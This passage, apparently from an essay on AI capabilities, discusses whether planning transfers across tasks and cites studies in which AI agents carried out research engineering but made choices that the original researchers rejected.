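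Their proposal also depends on some transfer. They want AI that learns new tasks quickly, and they suggest that world models could help it plan and handle tasks without specific training. So they are mainly arguing against trying to build one system that excels at everything. Their paper gives good reasons to expect specialists to perform best on particular tasks, but little reason to think that planning cannot transfer.

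Research is a useful case because it combines well-defined work with less defined judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the papers gave similar results.

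OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By the company's own measurements, its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct the work and set priorities.

The two case studies suggest that skill in carrying out a technical plan does not guarantee good judgement about which results are worth pursuing. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, and researchers may be hard to satisfy when they judge someone else's answer to their own question. The agents might also have planned well but not known what experts consider important. Researchers could test this by giving the agents a detailed account of what would make a result valuable, but letting them decide which experiments to run. If the agents then did well, their earlier difficulty was probably in judging what mattered. If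 they still chose poor experiments, that would be better evidence of a limit on how far their planning extends.
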